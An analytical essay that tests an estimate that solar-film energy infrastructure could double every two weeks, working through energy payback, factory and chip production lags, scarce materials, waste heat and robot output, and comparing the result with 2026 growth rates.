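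The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron, and release it by letting the iron rust. They return only about 55% of the energy put in, compared with 85 to 90% for lithium-ion batteries, but their materials take about a tenth as much energy to make for the same storage. A battery usually takes several times as much energy to make as it can hold, because it stores energy in chemical bonds and making its materials requires energy to form bonds of similar strength. Using a material that takes almost no energy to obtain, such as iron ore, avoids this.

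Based on Binder's figures, the batteries hold about twelve hours of average output, which is enough for a night but not for a cloudy week or a dim winter.

Leaving out the batteries cuts payback time from 4.3 days to 1.7 when users are nearby. When the power has to travel 1,000 kilometres, leaving them out raises payback time slightly, to 12.3 days, because a line without storage has to carry the noon peak and then stands idle at night, so it needs about 2.5 times as much conductor.

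### The factories have to multiply too

So far we have ignored the energy needed to build the smelters and film plants. In an ordinary economy this would hardly matter, because a smelter works for decades and the energy used to build it is tiny when spread over all the metal it makes. But in an economy that grows at a rate r per day, the average machine is only 1/r days old, so the energy used to build it has to be spread over that much shorter time.

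An aluminium smelting cell shows how much difference this makes. Building one takes about 2,630 gigajoules, and making a day's aluminium in it takes about 169. The cell therefore has to run for about 16 days before making the metal has used as much energy as building the cell did. If the economy grows at 0.1 a day, the average cell is ten days old, and its construction adds 263 gigajoules to the energy needed for each day's output, more than making the metal does.

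Binder makes this calculation for 36 processes. For each one, the days of payback that it contributes directly are multiplied by the days its equipment needs to break even. Aluminium smelting contributes 2.97 days and its cells take about 15.5 to break even, which gives 46 days squared. All 36 processes add up to 154, so the full payback time in days is

payback time = 10.4 + 154r

The growth rate is 1 divided by the payback time, which gives a quadratic equation:

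154r² + 10.4r = 1

r = (−10.4 + √(10.4² + 4 × 154)) / (2 × 154) ≈ 0.054 per day

The doubling time is 0.693 divided by the growth rate r, or about 13 days. It would be just over seven days if no factories had to be built. At this growth rate, the full payback time is nearly 19 days, of which the factories account for 8.

Building delays lengthen the doubling time to 16 days. Binder estimates that most of the plants take two or three weeks to build and that the hottest take up to five, because their linings crack if they heat up too quickly. An economy that doubles every 16 days grows more than fourfold in five weeks, so whoever starts a five-week plant has to size it for that larger economy.

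| Design | Payback of the grid alone | Factory term (days squared) | Doubling time | With delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users next to the panels, no storage | 1.7 days | 77 | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Users next to the panels, with storage | 4.3 days | 66 | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km line, no storage | 12.3 days | 443 | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km line, with storage | 10.4 days | 154 | 13 days | 16 days |

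The local grid without storage recovers the energy used to build it six times as fast as the central design, but it doubles only about twice as fast because its factories become the main limit. The factories also run only in daylight, so the grid needs more of them.

### How much could be wrong

Binder warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously, but thinks a payback time of around ten days is fairly robust. Solving the equation again with more pessimistic assumptions mostly supports this. The figures below are for the 1,000-kilometre grid with storage and leave out delays.

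| Change to the central case | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 13 days |
| Factories take twice as much energy to build | 16 days |
| The whole grid needs twice as much material | 21 days |
| Half of the energy goes to other uses | 21 days |
| Factories take ten times as much energy to build | 31 days |
| Nine-tenths of the energy goes to other uses | 81 days |

The rows about other uses matter most for forecasting the economy. Binder's figure of 13 days requires all the energy to go into building more grid and the factories for it, leaving none for robots, computers or houses. If only a tenth of the energy went into building the grid, the supply would take nearly three months to double.

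The technology's weakest points are the film and the batteries. The best cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, and Binder assumes complete panels will reach 25%, the top of the expected range. Nobody makes such a film in bulk. The manufacturer Swift Solar will sell another product while its perovskite-on-silicon panel goes through certification and field tests, according to the solar industry podcast Clean Power Hour. The film also needs a thin moisture barrier, which factories would have to deposit by a faster method than makers of flexible electronics use now. One battery catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, and the design needs it to last a year.

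Durability may matter less than this suggests. With a doubling time of 13 days, less than 1% of the panels are more than three months old, so growth would hardly slow if every panel failed at that age. Failure after one month would slow growth more, since a fifth of the panels are older than that. If the catalyst doesn't last, replacing it with a simpler one would lower the batteries' efficiency only from 55% to about 50%.

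The plant designs are harder to judge. Binder had the AI model Claude work out the lightest plant that could do each job for a year, and compared the ten most important with the equipment that American industries use today. Most are up to six times lighter relative to what they process, and two are heavier. The trucks are 19 times lighter, mainly because Binder assumes they run around the clock. Nobody has built any of these plants, but the table above suggests that a tenfold error would still leave a doubling time of about a month.

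Binder also repeated the calculation with the capital that American industry actually used in 2017, and got a doubling time of 32 days. In the same tables, today's solar farms take at least 13 months to double. So most of the speed-up comes from the thin, short-lived grid, and a smaller part from lighter factories.

Binder concludes from this that the system could double in about a month even if today's kind of factory built it. That goes too far, because the 32 days is only the limit that energy sets. By Binder's own figures, industry of the 2017 kind takes more than five months to double even when energy is free. The grid's suppliers could not double every month unless they needed far less machinery than industry usually does.

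Robot labour has a similar problem. The calculation includes the electricity that installation robots use, which is negligible, and some equipment for them, but it assumes there are enough robots. People now use energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts (TW), or 18 trillion watts. Binder takes installation times from tables for human crews. At those rates, installing an 18 TW grid would take about 10 billion hours of work, nearly all of it on towers and batteries. Finishing in 16 days would take about 27 million robots working without a break. Binder expects production to reach tens of millions of robots within a few years of AI being able to do all human cognitive work. That would be enough to start, but the number of robots would then have to double as fast as the grid.

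The central case also assumes that mines and factories are side by side, so materials spend no time in transit. Real ore deposits are scattered. Hauling everything 1,000 kilometres would take little energy, about 0.3 MJ a kilogram, but it would add time. Binder finds that even with a twelve-day delay at every link in the chain, all four designs would still double within about a month.

The estimate has drawn little public criticism since June. Vasco Grilo commented on Forethought's interview with Binder that such analyses show what is possible, not what is likely. That applies even more to this estimate than to the forecast of a year, which relies on production methods that have worked at scale. For this estimate to be right, a new kind of panel, a new battery and 36 new kinds of plant would also have to work together.

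### Seventeen weeks to cover the land

Solar film covering all the world's land would produce about 6,000 TW. Do the Math, a blog by the physicist Tom Murphy, gets a similar figure of about 7,000 TW by assuming 20% efficient panels. Going from 18 TW to 6,000 TW is a 333-fold increase, or 8.4 doublings, which would take 17 weeks if the grid doubled every two weeks.

| Limit | Power | Doublings from 18 TW | Time at two weeks each |
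|---|---|---|---|
| Film on a tenth of all land | 600 TW | 5.1 | 10 weeks |
| Film on all land | 6,000 TW | 8.4 | 17 weeks |
| All the sunlight that the Earth absorbs | 121,500 TW | 12.7 | 25 weeks |
| The whole output of the Sun | 380 trillion TW | 44 | 20 months |

Murphy wanted to show that ordinary growth can't last. He calculated that if energy use started at 12 TW and grew by 2.3% a year, people would need all the sunlight on land after 275 years. If energy use doubled every two weeks, the same growth would take 18 weeks.

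Nobody would cover all the land, since people need somewhere to live and grow food. But the share covered has little effect on how long the growth can last. Because the growth is exponential, halving the available land shortens it by only two weeks. Losses in the batteries and the line raise the film needed per delivered watt by about half, so all the land would deliver about 4,000 TW instead of 6,000, which shortens the growth by only a little over a week.

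A one-gigawatt pilot system, with about the output of a large power station, would need 14 doublings to match the 18 TW that people use now, which would take 28 weeks at two weeks per doubling. For most of that time, it would add almost nothing to the world's energy supply.

Slower growth beforehand would also leave less room for growth to speed up. Forethought points out that the closer the economy already is to the Earth's limits when an industrial explosion begins, the less time it has to accelerate. If energy use started out doubling every year and learning happened at the economy-wide rate, energy use would still take about seven and a half weeks to double by the time film covered all the land. Two-week doublings would then never happen on Earth, unless AI designed something like Binder's system before industry had grown very much.

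Once growth stopped, it would make sense to switch from film that lasts for a year to panels that last for decades. A grid covering all land would contain about 22 billion tonnes of carbon, mostly in the plastic. Replacing it every year without recycling would use up the world's reserves of coal, oil and gas in about 45 years.

### Scarce elements

Some materials would run short well before the land did. Binder lists how much of each element the grid needs and compares it with world reserves, which are the deposits that companies could mine profitably today. Dividing one by the other shows how far each reserve would stretch:

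| Element | Main use in the grid | Power at which reserves run out | Time from 18 TW at two weeks per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | Light-absorbing layers | about 60 TW | under 4 weeks |
| Iodine | Light-absorbing layers | about 70 TW | 4 weeks |
| Tin | Panel layers | about 480 TW | 9 to 10 weeks |
| Nickel | Batteries | about 540 TW | 10 weeks |
| Copper | Cables and converters | about 1,100 TW | 12 weeks |
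| Iron | Towers and batteries | about 3,200 TW | 15 weeks |

The shortages at the top of the table, which look the worst, may be the easiest to solve. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it costs more, and Binder thinks perovskite layers without caesium should be possible.

Copper and nickel are tighter limits than Binder suggests. Binder writes that copper would become a limit only once panels covered most of the land. But covering all land would take 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, and known resources, including deposits too poor to mine now, total 1.5 billion, enough for about 28% of the land. Known nickel resources would be enough for at least about 23%. Aluminium could replace much of the copper, though it would add some weight, and the battery could use a different electrode. Even if neither substitute worked, the copper limit would end the run only about four weeks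 earlier than the land limit.

Growth also depends on how fast mines can dig, not only on how much is in the ground. The first 18 TW would need 16 million tonnes of copper within about two weeks, and the world's mines take well over half a year to produce that much. Mining capacity would therefore have to increase many times over before the grid could grow this fast, and then keep doubling along with it.

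### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, puts the heat from present energy use at about 0.03 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, which is tiny. But it grows in proportion to energy use. Because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, a planet that absorbs 121,500 TW from the Sun and has to shed an extra P terawatts settles at about

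new temperature = 288 K × (1 + P / 121,500)^(1/4)

where 288 K, or 15°C, is the present average. By this formula an extra 1,700 TW warms the Earth by 1°C, and 6,000 TW warms it by 3.5°C. Extra water vapour and melting ice would make the real warming larger. If the power came from nuclear fission or fusion, 1,700 TW would be only 6.6 doublings away, or 13 weeks. A perfect fusion reactor would therefore not buy much more growth than a plastic film, and if people wanted to avoid even 1°C of warming it would buy less.

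Solar power adds less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. But pale desert reflects roughly a third of the light that falls on it. A dark solar film that reflected a tenth would absorb about 45 watts per square metre more than the sand, slightly more than the 40 watts of electricity it produced. Covering a tenth of the world's land this way would add roughly 1.3 watts per square metre averaged over the whole Earth, which is the same order of magnitude as the warming effect of the carbon dioxide that people have emitted so far. Dark ground would be a better choice, but it tends to be forest or farmland, where people least want solar panels.

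Naudé also calculates when the oceans would boil. That takes about 220,000 TW of extra heat, and Naudé finds that an economy growing by 35% a year would reach this level in about 26 years. The correct answer from the same inputs is 30 years, because Naudé assumes that energy use grows nine-tenths as fast as the economy but leaves this out of the calculation. With two-week doublings it would take 27 weeks. These are the times needed to reach a level of power that would eventually boil the oceans, and heating that much water at that power would take more than sixty years.

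The same delay applies to milder warming. The oceans warm over years and decades, so an economy that doubled every two weeks could far exceed a safe level of power use before the average temperature rose noticeably. Measured temperatures would be no use as a warning, so people would have to agree on a limit beforehand.

### Moving into space

Waste heat is the hardest of the Earth's limits to engineer around, according to 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a podcast interview. It would eventually push industry into space, where sunlight and minerals are more abundant. Computer chips are an obvious thing to move, since they can work almost anywhere. Beaming power from space to Earth would not help, because it would still turn into heat here, so the factories and computers that use the power have to move as well.

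A thin film would in some ways work better in space than on the ground. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, nearly seven times the average at a sunny site on the ground. In a suitable orbit there is no night, so the panels need no batteries, and they need no protection from rain. Lifting a kilogram out of the Earth's gravity takes at least 63 MJ, about one and a half times the energy needed to make a kilogram of the film, though real rockets use many times this minimum.

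Capturing the Sun's whole output would allow about 36 more doublings after the land ran out. Murphy notes that a shell only 4 millimetres thick around the Sun, at the Earth's distance, would need as much material as the whole Earth. A film as light as Binder's would need much less, nearly two-fifths of the Moon's mass.

Distance is a bigger obstacle to keeping up the pace. A spacecraft takes more than half a year to reach Mars, and an economy that doubled every two weeks would grow at least 8,000-fold in that time. Mines on other planets could not supply factories near the Earth fast enough, so each place would have to grow on its own, using local materials. Expanding to other stars could not sustain this speed of growth, because the nearest is more than four light years away and even light would take 110 doubling times to get there.

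## Could factories, chips and robots be built fast enough?

Long delays are a problem on Earth as well as on the way to Mars. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which is exceptionally fast for a large plant. If the economy doubled every two weeks, investors would have to fund such a factory from an economy about 4,000 times smaller than the one it would open in.

### How a delay slows growth

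Binder uses a model with a single industry to show what delays do. Suppose each unit of capital makes k units of new capital a year, and its owners reinvest everything. If new capital starts work at once, the stock grows at the rate k. Now suppose it starts work only after a production lag L. The capital that starts work today was paid for by the stock that existed a time L ago, which was smaller by a factor of e^(−rL), where r is the growth rate. So

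r = k × e^(−r × L)

Turning this round gives the productivity that a given doubling time T requires:

k = r × e^(r × L) = r × 2^(L/T)

Each doubling of the economy during the lag therefore doubles the amount each unit of capital has to produce. If the economy doubles every two weeks, the growth rate r is about 18 a year, so without a lag each unit would have to produce 18 times its own value a year. With a two-week lag, a stock half the present size produced today's new capital, so each unit has to produce 36 times its own value a year.

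| Production lag | To double every year, capital must make its own worth every | To double every two weeks, it must do so every |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 months | 20 days |
| 2 weeks | 17 months | 10 days |
| 84 days | 15 months | 8 hours |
| 168 days | 13 months | 7 minutes |

The best production methods that Binder has found take six to twelve months.

The 84 days in the table is half of the Shanghai factory's 168. Binder halves construction times because builders commit materials gradually, so the average load of steel waits half as long as the first. This works well if the economy doubles every year. If it doubles every two weeks, halving understates the effect of the delay. Counting lost growth, the first load is then about 4,000 times as expensive as the last, so the early loads largely determine the average. If materials arrived at an even pace, capital would have to produce output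 equal to its own value about every hour, rather than every eight hours. Builders could ease this requirement somewhat by installing the most expensive parts last.

More productive capital does little to offset a lag that is longer than the doubling time. The next table shows this for a lag of 84 days.

| New capital that each unit makes in a year | Doubling time with no lag | Doubling time with an 84-day lag |
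|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 10 months |
| 10 | 25 days | 9 weeks |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 25 days |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 14 days |
| 10,000 | 36 minutes | 10 days |

In the last step, capital becomes ten times as productive, but the doubling time falls by only four days, because nothing the machines make can add to production until the lag is over. Shortening the lag has a much larger effect. Starting from a two-week doubling time and an 84-day lag, doubling the productivity of capital cuts the doubling time to about 12 days, while halving the lag cuts it to 8.

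Production times differ greatly between goods. Binder estimates that it now takes three days to make steel, a week to make aluminium, three months to make a large power transformer and a year to make a ship's hull. In an economy that doubled every two weeks, the delay would multiply the cost of steel by 1.2, of a transformer by about 90 and of a ship by about 70 million. People could go a few months without new ships, but a power grid could hardly grow without new transformers.

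### Twelve weeks to make a chip

Robots and data centres need computer chips, which take unusually long to make. A chip factory builds up layers of circuitry on discs of silicon called wafers, in as many as 1,400 steps. According to EmbeddedRelated, a website for engineers, the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, said in 2021 that the process took 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips. Assembly and testing could add another six weeks, for a total of up to 26. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) uses these figures as a rough historical guide. More recent reports give similar times. Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years* puts fabrication and packaging at TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, at four to six months.

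If the economy doubled every two weeks and a wafer took 12 weeks to make, the economy would double six times before the wafer was finished. A fab would have to start 64 wafers for each one it completed, because the new wafers would supply an economy 64 times as large.

| Wafers | Time | Wafers started per wafer finished, doubling every year | Doubling every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidus's target for urgent orders | 15 days | 1.03 | 2 |
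| Binder's assumption for an automated fab | 30 days | 1.06 | 4 |
| Rapidus's target for ordinary orders | 50 days | 1.1 | 12 |
| Industry average in 2021 | 12 weeks | 1.2 | 64 |
| Slowest advanced wafers in 2021 | 20 weeks | 1.3 | 1,024 |
| Slowest, with assembly and testing | 26 weeks | 1.4 | 8,192 |

The factor of 64 applies to what goes in on the first day, such as the blank wafer. Chemicals, electricity and machine time go in throughout the 12 weeks. If they go in at a steady rate, their average factor is about 15.

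Even a 64-fold increase in the cost of chips is bearable if chips are a small enough part of the cost of new capital. If chips would make up a share c of that cost without any delay, and the delay multiplies the cost of chips by m, then it multiplies the total cost of new capital by 1 + c(m − 1). With m at 64, a share of 0.1% adds only 6% to the total, a share of 1% adds 63%, and a share of 10% makes new capital about seven times as expensive. As a rule of thumb, the delay is tolerable if c times m is well below 1.

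Robots and computing together make up about 2% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so chips might be about 1%, which looks just about tolerable. But that economy uses 2017 methods for everything else. To double every two weeks, it would have to make all its other capital at roughly a twentieth of the cost. If chips did not get cheaper too, their share would rise from 1% to 17%, and a 12-week delay would make new capital nearly twelve times as expensive.

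### Why wafers take so long

Processing the wafers takes up only a small part of the 12 weeks. *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (2026) analysed production records in which wafers spent only 20% of their time being processed and 29% in queues. The rest went on other things that added nothing to the product.

Fabs tolerate the queues because their machines are so expensive that they want to keep them busy. As EmbeddedRelated explains, a fab could easily get its wafers out faster by accepting a lower rate of production. The simplest queueing model shows how good a bargain this could be:

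total time = processing time / (1 − fraction of the time that machines are busy)

The total time is five times the processing time when machines are busy 80% of the time, but only twice when they are busy half the time. By this formula, a fab that installed 60% more machines for the same output could cut its total time from 12 weeks to just under five. It would then start about 5 wafers for each one it finished, instead of 64. Real fabs have other delays besides queues, but fabs in an economy growing this fast would clearly operate very differently.

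The Japanese chipmaker Rapidus promises advanced wafers in 50 days instead of the usual 120, and in 15 days for urgent orders, according to *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025). It processes every wafer one at a time, while other fabs do some steps in batches. This lowers the output of some machines and requires more expensive equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*. Mass production is due in 2027 (TrendForce, 2025), and Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* still describes the company's figures as targets.

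Simpler chips are also quicker to make. EmbeddedRelated cites an estimate of 1 to 1.5 days per layer of the pattern, or 0.8 days at the best fabs. An older 28-nanometre chip has 40 to 50 layers, while a 7-nanometre one has 80 to 85. At a day per layer, the older chip takes about six weeks.

Faster computing shortens the wait much less. *Between Spark and Silicon* notes that Nvidia, TSMC and the software company Synopsys sped up some of the calculations behind chip patterns 40 to 60 times, but the wafers took just as long to make.

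Building a fab takes much longer than making wafers in it. SIA's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022) gives 18 to 24 months as the average construction time. An economy doubling every two weeks would double 39 times in 18 months, growing by a factor of about 550 billion, and fabs could not be a small enough share of costs to make that delay workable. Even if a fab took six months, the economy would grow by a factor of about 8,000 in that time. So two-week doublings would need fabs that take weeks to build, or a stockpile of chips. A stockpile could support a short burst of growth, but to last for eight doublings it would have to hold 255 chips for every one in use at the start.

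### The argument over chips

One commenter on Binder's forecast of yearly doubling had long thought that doubling the production of advanced chips might be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital, and that doing so every year with current technology could be hard. Binder replied that chips need only a small part of the economy's capital, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and that building a larger chip industry can make up for long lead times. This cost-share argument works for yearly doubling, because a 12-week delay then adds less than a fifth to the cost of chips.

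The commenter was not convinced, and questioned whether spending a lot more money could expand such a complicated industry so quickly. They wrote that chips might become the limit after four doublings, even if they were not the limit at first. Another reader suggested that the difficulty might be limited to the machines that print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and that it would be much easier to increase production of older kinds of chip.

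Binder admitted to not having looked at chips in detail, and said the official tables might hide a shortage of them inside a larger industry. This matters because an input-output table treats everything in a row as interchangeable, so it cannot show that one type of machine has a single supplier. The commenter also did not think chips would rule out fast growth, and on balance expected a fairly rapid industrial explosion. They disagree about whether the economy could double in one year or would need several. Both assume lead times too long for the economy to double every two weeks.

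### How fast robot production could grow

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, looked for shortages of this kind in robots. Their study for Epoch AI, a research group, asks how quickly factories could respond if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They began with current production:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
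|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

They don't trust the six-month figure for humanoids, because there are very few of them and most buyers want them for research or publicity. Growth is much slower for established types of robot.

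War production gives some idea of how fast output can grow when demand surges. The fastest growth in the comparison was in American synthetic rubber during the Second World War, when output rose 4.65-fold a year, doubling about every five and a half months. Tank production grew almost as fast. Both industries could draw on the rest of a large economy for steel, machine tools and workers, yet even rubber output took nearly twelve times as long to double as Hanson's forecast requires for the whole economy.

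Factories are the first constraint on robot production. Denain and Rivière think that building a new one with unlimited funding would take six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting an American car plant could take as little as six months. They count the time until a factory starts producing, which is what matters for the lag. By that measure, the Shanghai factory took eight months, not 168 days.

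Most parts for humanoid robots would be easy to get. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The exception is the precision reducer, a set of gears that turns the fast, weak spin of a motor into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A basic humanoid needs six reducers of one type and four of another. The world makes about 3 million of the first type a year and about 2 million of the second, so either supply would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else bought any reducers.

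That is about 30 times present output, or five doublings. At the current pace, humanoid makers would reach the limit in two and a half years, which leaves time to build more reducer factories. If output doubled every two weeks, they would reach it in ten weeks, when a reducer factory started on the first day would still be months from opening, even in China.

If the surge in demand came at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think producers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Installing the first 18 terawatts of Binder's solar grid within about two weeks would take around 27 million robots, roughly three to five years of output at 5 to 10 million a year.

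These estimates cover the start of an expansion. They assume human engineers and workers, and mostly leave out robots that build more robots, which Denain and Rivière expect to matter a great deal later. Binder's calculation includes robots that build everything but, unlike these estimates, cannot account for reducers.

Robots have helped to make robots for decades. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a plant that Fujitsu Fanuc planned in Japan, where industrial robots would make other robots with only about 100 human supervisors. Yet the output of robotic arms now takes eight years to double, and assembly is only one step in making them.

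### How much of itself a factory can make

A replicator's closure is the share of its own parts and materials that it can make. The idea comes from a summer study that NASA sponsored in 1980 and published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). One of the study's teams designed a factory that would land on the Moon as a 100-ton "seed", mine the soil, and use solar power to build more of itself. The seed included mining robots, a chemical plant, workshops for making parts, and robots for assembly and repair.

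The team assumed that the factory could copy itself in one working year, or two calendar years in the team's growth table, presumably because solar power stops during the lunar night. According to *Feasibility*, the engineering part of the study, this was a trial value, and the team then roughly estimated the machinery needed to reach it. The study is therefore good evidence about what a self-copying factory needs, but not about how fast one could copy itself.

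The team divided closure into three questions: whether the factory can make every kind of part, whether it can make enough of each, and whether it can make them fast enough. The last, which they called throughput closure, sets the doubling time. A factory that can make all its own parts but takes a year to make its bearings can't double in two weeks.

Making every kind of part is hard because the machines that make them have parts that must also be made. Suppose making each kind of part adds, on average, m new kinds to the list of parts needed. If m is 1 or more, the list never ends. If m is below 1, a list that starts with 1,000 kinds grows to 1,000 / (1 − m), which is 2,000 when m is 0.5 and 10,000 when m is 0.9.

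Freitas and Merkle quote an argument that complete closure must be possible because the factories of the United States, taken together, can evidently make more factories. But this only shows that closure is possible for a whole industrial economy with people in it. As *Feasibility* says, nobody knew in 1980 how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space found that a factory could make 90 to 96% of what it needed. The remainder, which engineers nicknamed "vitamin parts", included chips, ball bearings and precision instruments. Chips are the worst case, because making a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment. The vitamin parts are largely the same ones that cause trouble for robot makers today.

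As with the starter packs for Feynman's workshop, even a 4% dependence on imports soon matters. Suppose outside suppliers can deliver, every two weeks, parts that weigh as much as the original factory. If the factory doubles every two weeks, its need for imports catches up with that supply quite quickly:

| Share of its own weight that the factory makes | Growth before imports run short | Time |
|---|---|---|
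| 90% | 10-fold | 7 weeks |
| 96% | 25-fold | 9 weeks |
| 99% | 100-fold | 13 weeks |
| 99.9% | 1,000-fold | 20 weeks |

After that, the factory can grow only as fast as its suppliers. Solar film that doubled every two weeks would cover all the world's land after about 17 weeks, so closure of 99.9% would work as well as 100% for a burst of growth on Earth, but 96% would not.

### Smaller plants, simpler parts and shorter journeys

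Faster construction alone would not be enough. Removing every production lag from Binder's calculation with 2017 methods raises the growth rate only from 0.68 to 0.79 a year, while doubling every two weeks requires a rate of 18 a year. Capital would also have to become far more productive and start work far sooner. The economy could double every two weeks with an average lag of two weeks if capital produced output equal to its own value every ten days, or with a lag of four weeks if it did so every five days.

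Smaller plants would shorten the lag because each could start work while others were still being built. In one version of the NASA study's growth table, every factory builds its own copy, which does nothing until it is complete. In the other, all the factories work on one copy at a time, so each new one starts work much sooner. The machines are equally productive in both versions, but after 20 working years the first has about 524,000 factories and the second has about 272 million. Making the machines smaller, as Feynman proposes, would also help.

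Some delays would remain even in a small plant. Precast concrete can take two weeks to cure, which is a full doubling time. Designers could use bolted steel instead, but they could not avoid the slow first heating of furnaces. Binder expects AI to cut most production times only to about a third of their current length.

Simpler designs shorten the list of parts. *Are self replicating machines feasible* argues that standard parts will be essential, because every component needs its own set of manufacturing processes. Using fewer chemical elements also reduces the raw material needed. The NASA team estimated that a factory with the mix of 84 elements that American industry used would have to process nearly 3,000 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of new factory, compared with 45 kilograms for a design that used only 18 elements.

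Robots could be simpler too. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière estimate that hands this complicated could increase demand for reducers threefold or more. But much warehouse work and light manufacturing doesn't need such hands, and a robot with good software can do precise work with a plain gripper. Simplifying the chips is harder, because a robot that runs on older chips needs more of them or has to get its intelligence from advanced chips in a data centre.

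Production would also have to be local. Chinese robot makers already benefit from having suppliers, assemblers and customers in the same cluster, which lets them improve their designs quickly. A century ago Henry Ford went further at River Rouge, near Detroit, where a single plant turned ore, coal and limestone into finished cars. The plant made nearly every part of a car, but it did not make copies of itself, and its rubber still came from Brazil. If the economy doubled every two weeks and rubber took three weeks to ship, nearly three tonnes would have to leave port for each tonne arriving at the same time.

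## Does anything in today's economy already grow that fast?

Nothing large enough to matter economically doubles every two weeks. Of the quantities whose growth people watch most closely in 2026, the fastest-growing double every three to six months, and most of those measure how good or how cheap AI is. Solar panels and industrial robots take years to double. These figures matter to the forecast because, in Hanson's account, a new growth mode should already be growing at about its eventual rate while it is still too small to noticeably change world growth.

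### Journals in 1750

Hanson finds signs of such early growth before both past transitions. People who lived on domesticated plants and animals seem to have multiplied exponentially for several thousand years before farming became dominant around 5000 BC. His example for industry is the number of scientific journals, which was already doubling about every 15 years in 1750. World product did not double that fast until about two hundred years later, in the second half of the twentieth century.

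Hanson treats the match as only weak evidence that science was the key to the new mode. A match is also easy to find in hindsight, because measures of science grew at different rates. Important discoveries doubled every 20 years, for example, and the number of American engineers every 10. Nor was the growth of journals steady. Between 1650 and 1750 they doubled only about every 30 years, so someone who applied the test to journals in 1700 would have forecast an industrial doubling time of 30 years, twice the eventual 15. That is slightly better than extrapolating from earlier speed-ups, which would have given four to six years. But nobody in 1700 had a reason to track journals rather than coffee houses, which were also spreading fast.

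### The growth rates of 2026

A growth factor over any period converts to a doubling time like this:

doubling time = length of period × 0.693 / ln(growth factor)

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. At that rate, its revenue would double in 5.4 months (3 × ln 2 / ln 1.47).

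| Measure | Latest growth | Arithmetic | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task that AI can do | 10-fold a year | 12 × 0.693 / 2.31 | 3.6 months |
| Efficiency of AI training methods | 6-fold a year | 12 × 0.693 / 1.79 | 4.6 months |
| Anthropic's revenue | 47% a quarter | 3 × 0.693 / 0.385 | 5.4 months |
| Computing power of leading AI companies | 3- to 4-fold a year | 12 × 0.693 / 1.10 to 1.39 | 6 to 7.6 months |
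| AI chips made per year | 2-fold a year | 12 × 0.693 / 0.693 | 12 months |
| Solar capacity | 32% in 2024 | 0.693 / 0.279 | 2.5 years |
| Industrial robots in use | 9% in 2024 | 0.693 / 0.086 | 8 years |
| World product | 3.2% a year | 0.693 / 0.0315 | 22 years |

The task lengths come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the training figure, and 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the two computing figures. The International Renewable Energy Agency counted 1,865 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2024, and the International Federation of Robotics counted 4.66 million industrial robots.

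Even the fastest of these measures takes nearly eight times as long to double as Hanson's forecast requires for the whole economy.

### Better, cheaper or more

Task length measures difficulty. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving a thousand one-hour problems counts as doing a one-hour task a thousand times. So running twice as many copies of a model to do twice as much work would not change the measure.

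The doubling time of a quality measure also depends on the scale. Ho and colleagues combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. On that scale the best models improve along a roughly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. A formula converts capability into task length:

task length = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

Adding 0.55 units a year multiplies the task length by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, which means doubling every four months. The same progress is linear in those units and exponential in task length. Measuring steel in tonnes leaves much less room to choose a scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also finds that a tenfold increase in task length from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

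The trend is a fairly solid description of progress on METR's own tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. (Overstating every human time by the same factor raises every model's score by that factor and doesn't change the doubling time.) The reanalysis could not test for one possible bias, that METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks. Progress has also sped up, since a January update by METR (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

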